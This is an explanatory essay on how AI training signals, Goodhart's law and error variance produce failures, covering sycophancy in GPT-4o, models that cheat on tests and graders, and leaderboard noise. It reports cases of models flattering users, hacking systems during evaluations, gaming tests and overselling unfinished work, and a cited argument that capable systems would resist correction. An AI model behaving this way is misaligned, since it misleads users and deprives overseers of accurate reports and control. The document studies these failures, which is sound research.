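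Byrnes's example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits Byrnes's prediction that more weight on approval brings more flattery, although it also shows that the balance between signals matters. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because users in a small trial liked it. Such a trial is poorly suited to catching flattery because it measures much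 the same approval that caused the problem.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Take a prompt from a user with a false belief, and let A(y) be 1 if the reply y agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Before this training, the model gives each reply with probability π₀(y). Ideal training on a reward r, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, changes this to

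π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(βr(y)) / Z,

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The share of replies that agree then changes by

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

The covariance, taken over the original model's replies, is positive when agreeing replies tend to have the larger values of exp(βr).

Suppose the customer with the sale coat says she believes she has thirty days to return it, and the chatbot initially agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing reply earns a reward of 1 and every correction earns 0, agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If the chatbot were confident enough of the facts to agree only 0.1% of the time at first, β = 2 would raise that to just 0.7%, because the training would have little agreement to amplify.

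When β is small, the direction of the change depends only on whether agreement or correction has the higher average reward, and that depends on the people who compared the replies. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, and uses the standard formula for doing so, agreement gets the higher average reward when

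average of ln(P / (1 − P)) > 0.

Training may not make a model agree more, even if the agreeing response wins most comparisons. Suppose that response has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, because agreeing there would be dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so gentle training would make the model agree less.

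Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since a user who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings this way.

To find out how common the bias is, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt in a large set and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, so some of the measured gap may reflect style. Even so, the result qualifies Byrnes's rule. Human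 approval produces flattery on prompts where raters reward it, and the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts tested.

Based on this analysis, developers could repair the failure by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the coat example, a penalty of 1 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep agreement at 30%. But developers would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

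### Automatic checkers and model judges

Automatic checking suits tasks where a program can recognise success, such as when code passes its tests or an answer matches the key. The program doesn't check how the model got there, so a model that steals the answer key scores as well as one that solves the problem. Byrnes compares the result to a genie that grants wishes literally. His example is a set of incidents in 2026 in which models broke into real systems during tests. In one of them, an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

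When the judge is another language model, it checks the output against a list of criteria. Byrnes doesn't expect literal-genie behaviour here, because the judge can understand roughly what the instructions were meant to achieve. He predicts sensible behaviour on tasks the judge can follow. On harder tasks he predicts trickery, because the judge gets confused and a model trained at length to convince it will learn which tricks work.

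Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Ryan Greenblatt's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 up to April 2026. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code. It reported that the old code was there to keep the program backward compatible. When asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

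One of Greenblatt's observations fits Byrnes's mechanism especially well. When he had other AIs review the work, the write-ups sometimes persuaded them that a model had succeeded when it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

Greenblatt suspects the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, but he doesn't single out grading by models. He says his use is unusual because he runs models unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks, and that he often can't tell misalignment from lack of ability. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work.

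*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides better-controlled evidence that reinforcement learning teaches models to serve their graders. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run for capabilities, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one of two equivalent ways of writing Python code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses a given style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 points.

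The gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. In the later version, honesty depended much more on what the model believed the grader rewarded. These results support a general link between grading and behaviour, but they don't show that programs and model judges produce different kinds of misbehaviour, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's scheme.

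### Models trained on several signals

Byrnes has heard that developers now rely heavily on a mix of automatic checkers and model judges. He expects a model trained this way to work out from context which is grading it, and to be ruthless when it is a checker and deceptive when it is a judge.

Byrnes was responding to *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), in which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist describes a puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. Yet nostalgebraist used the model almost every day and wasn't sure of ever having seen it cheat. Byrnes first suggested that a late stage of training on comparisons by human experts had improved its everyday behaviour. He then partly withdrew this and said he should have been talking about model judges. The behaviour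 seemed to fit either training signal, so it is hard to infer the signal from the behaviour alone.

One alternative explanation, from a reader of nostalgebraist's post, is that graded tests usually involve long runs without supervision, whereas everyday users check in often and correct mistakes. If this explains the failures, Greenblatt's long unsupervised runs would go wrong for the same reason as METR's tests, whatever signals the models were trained on.

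Jan Betley, who worked on the insecure-code experiments, offers a different account in *RL creates split personas* (2026). When a model earns a reward by cheating, training teaches it that cheating is acceptable, both in general and in situations like this one. Training in other settings cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one. The model ends up with different characters for different contexts, and none of these characters has to be thinking about a grader. Betley doesn't know whether this account is better than grader-pleasing, and thinks each may explain different failures.

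Meanwhile, nostalgebraist doubts that overselling is an attempt to fool anyone. Opus keeps overselling even after a user has made clear that it is unwelcome, which looks more like a habit that was once rewarded than a strategy for winning over a judge. Training with a model judge could still have produced this habit, as Byrnes proposes, but "trickster" would be a misleading name for it.

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) reports a rough experimental test. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B pairs of prompts, one saying that a script would verify the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity, then added or subtracted that difference while the model did other tasks. Shifting it towards the script made the model more violent in simulated scenarios and less agreeable. Shifting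 it towards the person made the model more sycophantic on three tests, though the researchers are less confident of these results. These changes match Byrnes's predictions. However, the shift towards the person also increased deception in text adventure games and cheating on impossible programming tasks, which does not match his predictions.

The two kinds of prompt also differed in their grading criteria, since the script checked for a correct answer and the person judged overall quality. A reader repeated some of the tests, varying the grader and the criterion separately. The grader had more effect on whether the model pursued a high score at the expense of a good answer, while the criterion had more effect on whether it leaked secrets. The leaking result is uncertain because a random change to the model's activity also affected leaking. The rate was 94% when the reader subtracted the change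 and 48% when they added it.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues give stronger evidence that the content of a reward matters in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with conversations in which they rewarded the model for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, using written criteria for each conversation. The resulting model beat one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking. It was significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still cheated less in programming tasks.

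If a model applied those criteria, as is common, then more approval by a model led to less trickery. Byrnes could answer that the judge was good enough for these conversations, but then the judge's quality explains the result, not the fact that it is a model. He has himself suggested separating approval that teaches good conduct from approval that raises performance.

### Three specification errors or three signals

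One reader thought the old division still applied, with imitation going wrong through bad generalisation and the other three signals going wrong because an overseer rewards the wrong thing. The rule that DeepMind's team used in 2022 would also class flattery, a stolen answer key and a fooled judge as specification gaming, since each received a reward it shouldn't have. Imitation might even join them, because Google DeepMind's 2025 paper counts flawed training data as a flawed specification, and Byrnes's four categories would then all be types of outer misalignment.

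The objection is largely right about the causes, but the finer division still helps developers choose a repair. Shapira and colleagues note that when a program meant to check correctness favours wrong answers, someone has specified it badly. When a reward learned from human comparisons favours agreement, it may accurately reflect what people preferred. Developers can correct the program, but collecting more comparisons from the same people would only reproduce the bias. The objection also leaves out failures of generalisation under the other three signals. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to please its grader could misbehave where nobody is grading, even if the grader was perfect throughout training.

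The scheme's main advantage is that developers choose the training signals. Without knowing what goals a model has, they can give less weight to thumbs-up ratings or replace an easily fooled judge. People outside the company rarely know the mix of signals, so the scheme is much harder for them to apply.

The categories also overlap. Another reader observed that people who grade for AI companies often score long transcripts against written criteria, as model judges do, and that model judges can play the part of human users. Byrnes accepts the overlap but thinks people and models are not won over by exactly the same things.

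The scheme covers two of the three versions of the shop's wrong answer. The star ratings are a form of human approval, and the chatbot learned the 400 mislabelled answers by imitation, although a contractor's copying error isn't really the kind of human vice Byrnes had in mind. The outdated help page doesn't fit anywhere, because nothing was wrong with the training. Even when training is at fault, the scheme may not lead to the quickest repair. OpenAI first reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the earlier model.

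## Proxy measures that break under optimisation

Thumbs-up buttons, star ratings and benchmark scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. A proxy can mislead people even when no model is learning from it. For example, a company that tests ten finished models and buys the one with the highest score is relying on that score to get a good model, even though it hasn't trained anything.

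Goodhart's law is the usual name for the way a proxy measure can fail under optimisation. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975, and the best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more exactly, as optimisation that causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Optimisation here can be as simple as discarding every option that scores below a threshold.

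Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which Garrabrant had introduced in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The post illustrates them with the correlation between height and basketball skill.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for the error in it | The best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse |
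| Extremal | At extreme values, the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did | The tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal games the proxy | Aspiring players lie about their height |

### Half of the winner's lead is luck

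Suppose the company's ten models each have a true quality G, and that the benchmark score is

M = G + ξ,

where ξ is measurement error. G and ξ are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winner's expected score is 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. Its expected true quality is only 1.09.

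| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Expected quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality and error vary equally in this example, so on average each supplies half of a high score's lead. In general, if quality has variance a and the error has variance b, the genuine share of the lead is a / (a + b). If the error had half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of the lead would be genuine. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to normal errors that depend on quality. If c is the covariance between the two, the share becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

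The top scorer's true quality keeps rising with the number of candidates because it is a fixed share of a rising score. The company should therefore still buy the top scorer, but it would be wrong to expect a quality of 2.18. A second test with independent errors would correct that estimate. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid.

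*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the post, objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, since an imperfect measure that is just as informative at the top of the range is still a good measure. The objection is partly right, because an extra point of score still predicts half a point of quality on average. But scores become worse at telling the top candidates apart. In the example, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.30 among the top 1%.

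The same thing happens on real leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, when it listed 173 models, with two tied for first place at 79.2%. To estimate how much luck in the choice of tasks had inflated the top score, they repeatedly drew smaller random sets from the 500, found the winner on each set, and compared its score there with its score on all 500. After scaling for the size of the sets, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 percentage points, which is large compared with the gaps between leading models. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. They estimated that the benchmark could not reliably separate the top 13 models.

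A correction for luck in the sample of tasks was tested on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, but it can't show whether the tasks resemble the work a buyer needs done.

### When stronger selection makes things worse

In the extremal variant, the true quality of the selected option can fall. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. A proxy based on ordinary cases may be too simple to hold in unusual ones, or the relationship between the proxy and true quality may change beyond some point, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures it.

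Developers of language models run into this problem when they filter text from the web. They commonly train a small classifier to distinguish a collection of good text from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores as most similar to the good text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of documents and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell.

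Gao attributes the fall to regressional Goodhart. But stricter selection never lowers quality when the errors are independent and normal, and Gao's follow-up test points to the extremal variant. The classifier used OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, as its example of good text. When filtering became very strict, the share of text resembling books or medical abstracts dropped sharply, although neither is bad text. Similarity to OpenWebText2 was a reasonable way to remove junk but a poor way to choose among decent documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a related bias in such classifiers towards text far from the ordinary web pages.

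Filtering can also hurt because it leaves less text, a problem that has little to do with Goodhart's law. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a sample of unfiltered web text with five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text after enough training. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. A shortage of text can't explain Gao's result, because every model in that experiment trained on 40 gigabytes.

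The same rise and fall can occur after training. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows if the scores of wrong answers are lower on average but vary more than those of correct answers.

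Suppose a reward model gives correct answers scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. With ten of each, the best correct answer has an expected score of 2.54 and the best wrong answer 2.15. With a thousand of each, the figures are 4.24 and 4.54, so the highest-scoring answer is now more likely to be wrong. A higher score is good evidence of a correct answer in the ordinary range, but the very highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

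Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This is a rough guide. It gives about 23 answers in the example, whereas the expected top scores actually cross at about 200.

They also scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a model with a maths or programming problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, stopping at an estimated turning point improved accuracy where extra samples did harm, but not where accuracy was still rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers kept accuracy rising with N on a set of maths problems where accuracy under ordinary best-of-N sampling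 rose and then fell. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for two other patterns, in which true reward falls from the start or falls first and recovers later.

Optimising even the simple sum M = G + ξ can be harmful if the error has a heavy tail, with huge errors much more common than under a bell curve. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Their results suggest that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive. The line between the regressional and extremal variants therefore depends partly on the shape of the error distribution, and *Goodhart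 Taxonomy*'s advice to take the top scorer is safe only when that shape is favourable.

### Changing the proxy and gaming it

Causal Goodhart requires someone to change the proxy, not just select by it. Suppose the clothing shop notices that its most successful chats are short, because customers leave once they have a clear answer. It then limits every chat to three messages. Chats become shorter, but nobody gets a better answer, and some customers leave without one. The shop could have safely used length to pick out good chats from last month's records, since picking a chat doesn't change what the chatbot told the customer.

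Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both improve, but one becomes a weaker predictor of the other. Similarly, a developer who adds benchmark-style questions to a model's fine-tuning data may raise the model's score more than its usefulness.

In the adversarial variant, another party games the measure. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of replies, let some developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated the effect and found that a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had entered only once. The inflation is regressional, as in the table of winners, but the developer causes it deliberately.

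This overlap is a weakness of the classification, because the other variants describe how a proxy fails, while "adversarial" describes who is responsible. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* finds the adversarial category too broad for similar reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant do divide it into two groups. In one, another party exploits a measure that it knows someone will use for selection. In the other, called cobra effects, the person setting the measure creates the incentive. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed the snakes.

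### Matching the variants to specifications

In 2019 Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to combine the four variants with the ideal, design and revealed specifications (roughly, what designers want, what they write down and what the system does). They found that they needed two more levels. The model specification is the best objective designers could express in their chosen formalism, such as a reward function over a given set of states. The implementation specification is the code that runs.

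| Gap between | Variant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal and model | Regressional | No reward function of the chosen kind captures everything people want |
| Model and design | Extremal | The CoastRunners boat circles for points |
| Design and implementation | Causal | An agent changes its reward function to reward rocks instead of diamonds |
| Implementation and revealed | None in particular | Training produces a learned optimiser with another goal |

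They also put side effects in the extremal row. If a reward doesn't depend on whether a vase gets broken, many plans that earn the maximum reward will break it. Adversarial effects have no row of their own, because an adversary can exploit any gap between the ideal and the code.

The mapping helps show where a repair is needed, since a better objective won't fix code that an agent can overwrite. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure that the model specification separates regressional from extremal effects, because a badly chosen formalism could also cause systematic errors. Leaderboards are also hard to fit into the mapping. The inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified come from having only 500 tasks, and would remain even if the designers had chosen the ideal formalism. The winning score also has no revealed specification, because it isn't an agent.

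### Several optimisers at once

Most of these cases have one person or program optimising one proxy. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the variants to several optimisers that affect one another, and lists five kinds of failure:

- **Accidental steering:** their combined actions push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
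- **Coordination failure:** they get in each other's way although their goals are compatible, as when scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** one exploits the gaps in another's model, as a chess program might choose the openings its opponent plays worst.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** one feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence, for example with fake reviews.
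- **Goal co-option:** one controls the computer another runs on, and changes its reward, data or output.

A simple model shows how accidental steering differs from the single-agent case. Each agent i adds an amount xᵢ to a shared total X, and all of them want a high value of

G = a + X if X ≤ T, and a − X if X > T.

If the threshold T is 10 and each agent adds 3, three agents raise G to a + 9, and a fourth brings it down to a − 12. No agent comes near the threshold alone, and an agent that sees only its own contribution can't tell when to stop. Manheim compares this to overfishing, where boats in each region take a catch that looks sustainable until the whole population collapses.

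Another of the paper's examples fits less well. Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until a biology book was listed at tens of millions of dollars. This was a failure of interaction, but it is hard to see as over-optimisation because both programs followed fixed formulas and neither was searching for a better result.

In the discussion under *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim says that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The extension therefore mostly adds new causes rather than new ways for a proxy to fail. It is still useful for choosing repairs, because improving one agent's proxy would not have saved the fish.

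### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the results about heavy tails to argue that developers of general-purpose AI must limit how far they optimise it. Their argument begins with the claim that training never fully achieves its objective. If L is the loss over all the situations a model will meet, then

L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

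Optimisation error arises because training stops short of the best parameters, estimation error because the data are finite, and approximation error because a given network can't represent every function. None of the three can be negative, and in practice none is zero. The paper adds that the objective never captures everything developers intend, because human preferences are vague and often inconsistent.

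These premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that a gap exists. In the example with ten models, the error varied as much as quality did, and stronger selection still helped every time.

The conclusion requires both that a gap exists and that it makes optimisation harmful. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, but infer from them that the outcome depends mostly on how thick the error's tail is relative to the goal's. They think a thin-tailed error is unlikely because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that its objective doesn't constrain, so they consider harm under continued optimisation a plausible default.

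They don't measure any tails, and having many sources of error doesn't make a tail heavy, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Tail thickness is also an unreliable guide when the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi, whose work the paper cites, construct a case in which stronger selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

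Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that a capable system would by then resist correction. The second claim is the main reason for urgency. It comes from a separate argument that agents with almost any goal benefit from staying in operation and gaining resources, and it doesn't follow from Goodhart's law. For someone who accepts this claim, the risk of irreversibly losing control could justify stopping early even if the harmful case were improbable.

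The paper suggests ending training early or restricting what a model can represent, but if the turning point is unknowable, developers can't tell whether a given limit falls on the safe side of it. Sometimes, however, developers can look for the turning point as they go. With maths problems, for example, they can check whether extra samples are still improving accuracy. The paper's concern is most reasonable for goals like satisfying human preferences, which have no answer key. The argument supports caution and independent checks in such cases, but it doesn't show that a general limit is necessary.

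### Proxies without a policy

Goodhart's law can be applied wherever there is a proxy and some way of selecting or acting on it, without identifying a policy, a reward or a learned goal. It therefore covers choosing a model from a leaderboard, web pages for a training set, or one answer out of a thousand. It also covers the shop's limit on chat length and the accuracy benchmarks that encourage models to guess.

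It does not cover the February help page, because a perfect measure of relevance would not have updated the search index. The 400 mislabelled answers are a less clear case. The labels stood in for correct answers, but they were wrong before optimisation began, and the chatbot learned them. Manheim excludes cases like this, in which a system learns unacceptable behaviour from biased training data, and calls them more basic failures of system design.

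## Consistent errors and random errors

Suppose someone asks the shop's support system about the sale coat a hundred times. It might answer "thirty days" every time, or it might say that forty times and give the right answer, "fourteen", the other sixty. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, sort failures by this difference, whatever caused them. They divide a model's error into two parts:

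error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ between runs on the same task. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, which for a set of questions is

error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and a value of 1 means its average answer is right and its mistakes all come from random variation around that average.

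Statistics textbooks use the same equation, but their variance measures how much models disagree when a statistician retrains a model many times with different data or random starting values. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model repeatedly. Its answers vary because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and in some tests because the sample questions in the prompt also change. If a developer trained ten chatbots and each always gave its own wrong number of days, the textbook variance would be high, but each chatbot's error-incoherence would be 0.

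The calculation needs a right answer to compare with, but no reward, policy or learned goal, so it works for an image classifier, a text predictor or the shop's whole support system. It also covers the error caused by the outdated help page, which fitted neither the training signals nor Goodhart's law. The page leads the system to answer "thirty days" on every run, so the error is all bias.

### One pass-or-fail test

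Suppose a model passes a test with probability p. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the target is 1 and the model's average score is p. Then

error = 1 − p,

bias² = (1 − p)²,

variance = p(1 − p),

and dividing the variance by the error leaves p. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate. (A model that always passes has no error to divide.)

The last column of the table gives an alternative measure, outcome consistency, from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It equals (2p − 1)², which is 1 for a model that always passes or always fails and 0 for one that passes half the time.

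| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

A model that passes a test nine times in ten is as predictable as one that passes once in ten, but its error-incoherence is nine times as high. If a developer improves a model's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.9, its error-incoherence also rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though its variance falls by almost two thirds. A more capable model's higher error-incoherence on a single such test therefore provides no information beyond the fact that the model is more capable.

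The measure is more informative across many tests, where it equals the average pass rate with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. Two equally accurate models, each passing half the time overall, can then score differently. A model that passes every test on half its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.5, while one that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest has an error-incoherence of 0. Multiple-choice questions also add information, because wrong answers can differ. A model that is never right but spreads its choices evenly over three wrong options scores 1/3 rather than 0 on the squared-error version of the measure.

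### What the researchers tested

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025.

| Setting | Task | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 30 per question |
| MMLU | 5,700 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | 30 per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 programming tasks with automatic tests | 30 per task |
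| Safety questions | Questions about matters such as being disconnected | 30 per question |
| Synthetic optimiser | Steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | 4,096 starting points |

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs consisted of three runs with each of ten sets of sample questions. The main measure for multiple-choice questions replaces squared distance with the logarithmic loss used in supervised learning. The error is the average loss over the runs, the bias is the loss of a single prediction pooled from the runs by a kind of average, and the variance is the error minus the bias. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed and used the squared-error version of the measure.

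The safety questions came from an existing set that asks models about self-preservation and about accepting changes to their training objectives. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run when asked about being disconnected. The researchers also removed the answer options and measured how much the free-text replies varied. There was no single right reply, so this part of the study measured variance but not bias.

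In the synthetic setting, they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, which makes this a deliberate version of a learned optimiser. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned from a program that walks step by step to the bottom of a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and A sets how steeply the sides curve in each direction. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each starting point. The networks always chose the likeliest next digit, so the variance here is between starting points, not between repeated runs of the same task.

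### Longer reasoning goes with more scatter

The most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found this pattern in every setting where they could measure it. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took, and in the synthetic setting it rose with the number of steps.

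Models reason for longer about harder questions and make more mistakes on them, but more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. On a single pass-or-fail test, a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence. For it to rise on harder questions, the mistakes also have to become less repetitive. The result therefore doesn't follow from the greater number of mistakes alone, although one reader called it trivial for that reason.

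To hold the question fixed, the researchers then split each question's runs at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent, so neither question difficulty nor pass rate can explain the gap.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long chain can justify more. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, illustrates a related confound. Longer reasoning went with less biased estimates in most of the models tested, but a model's first estimate appeared to influence both the length of its reasoning and the bias.

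When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The correlation between length and incoherence is therefore well supported, but it doesn't show that making a model think for longer will make its errors more random. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives the correlation some independent support. As outputs grew longer, the most common answer became more accurate, but at the greatest lengths single answers also differed from it more often.

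Running the model several times and pooling the answers is a simple way to reduce scatter. With 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini, the researchers found that averaging E answers divided the variance by about E, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. Pooling is much harder for an agent acting in the world, because an action it has already taken, such as sending a refund, can't be averaged with other attempts.

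### Larger models give mixed results

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the latter trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. In the synthetic setting, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

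The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". The LessWrong user RobertM objects to this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointing out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. In the comments, one of the paper's authors replies that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of three kinds of evidence: the synthetic networks and a survey. In the survey, five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities included animals, famous people, institutions and AI models. The survey records impressions of coherence in the everyday sense, so it is weak evidence about the variance of a model's errors.

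The rise in error-incoherence on hard questions may also reflect progress, because the measure can increase when a larger model sometimes answers a question that a small model never gets right. Differences in pass rates don't explain the finding about length, where the researchers compared equally accurate runs.

### Newer models

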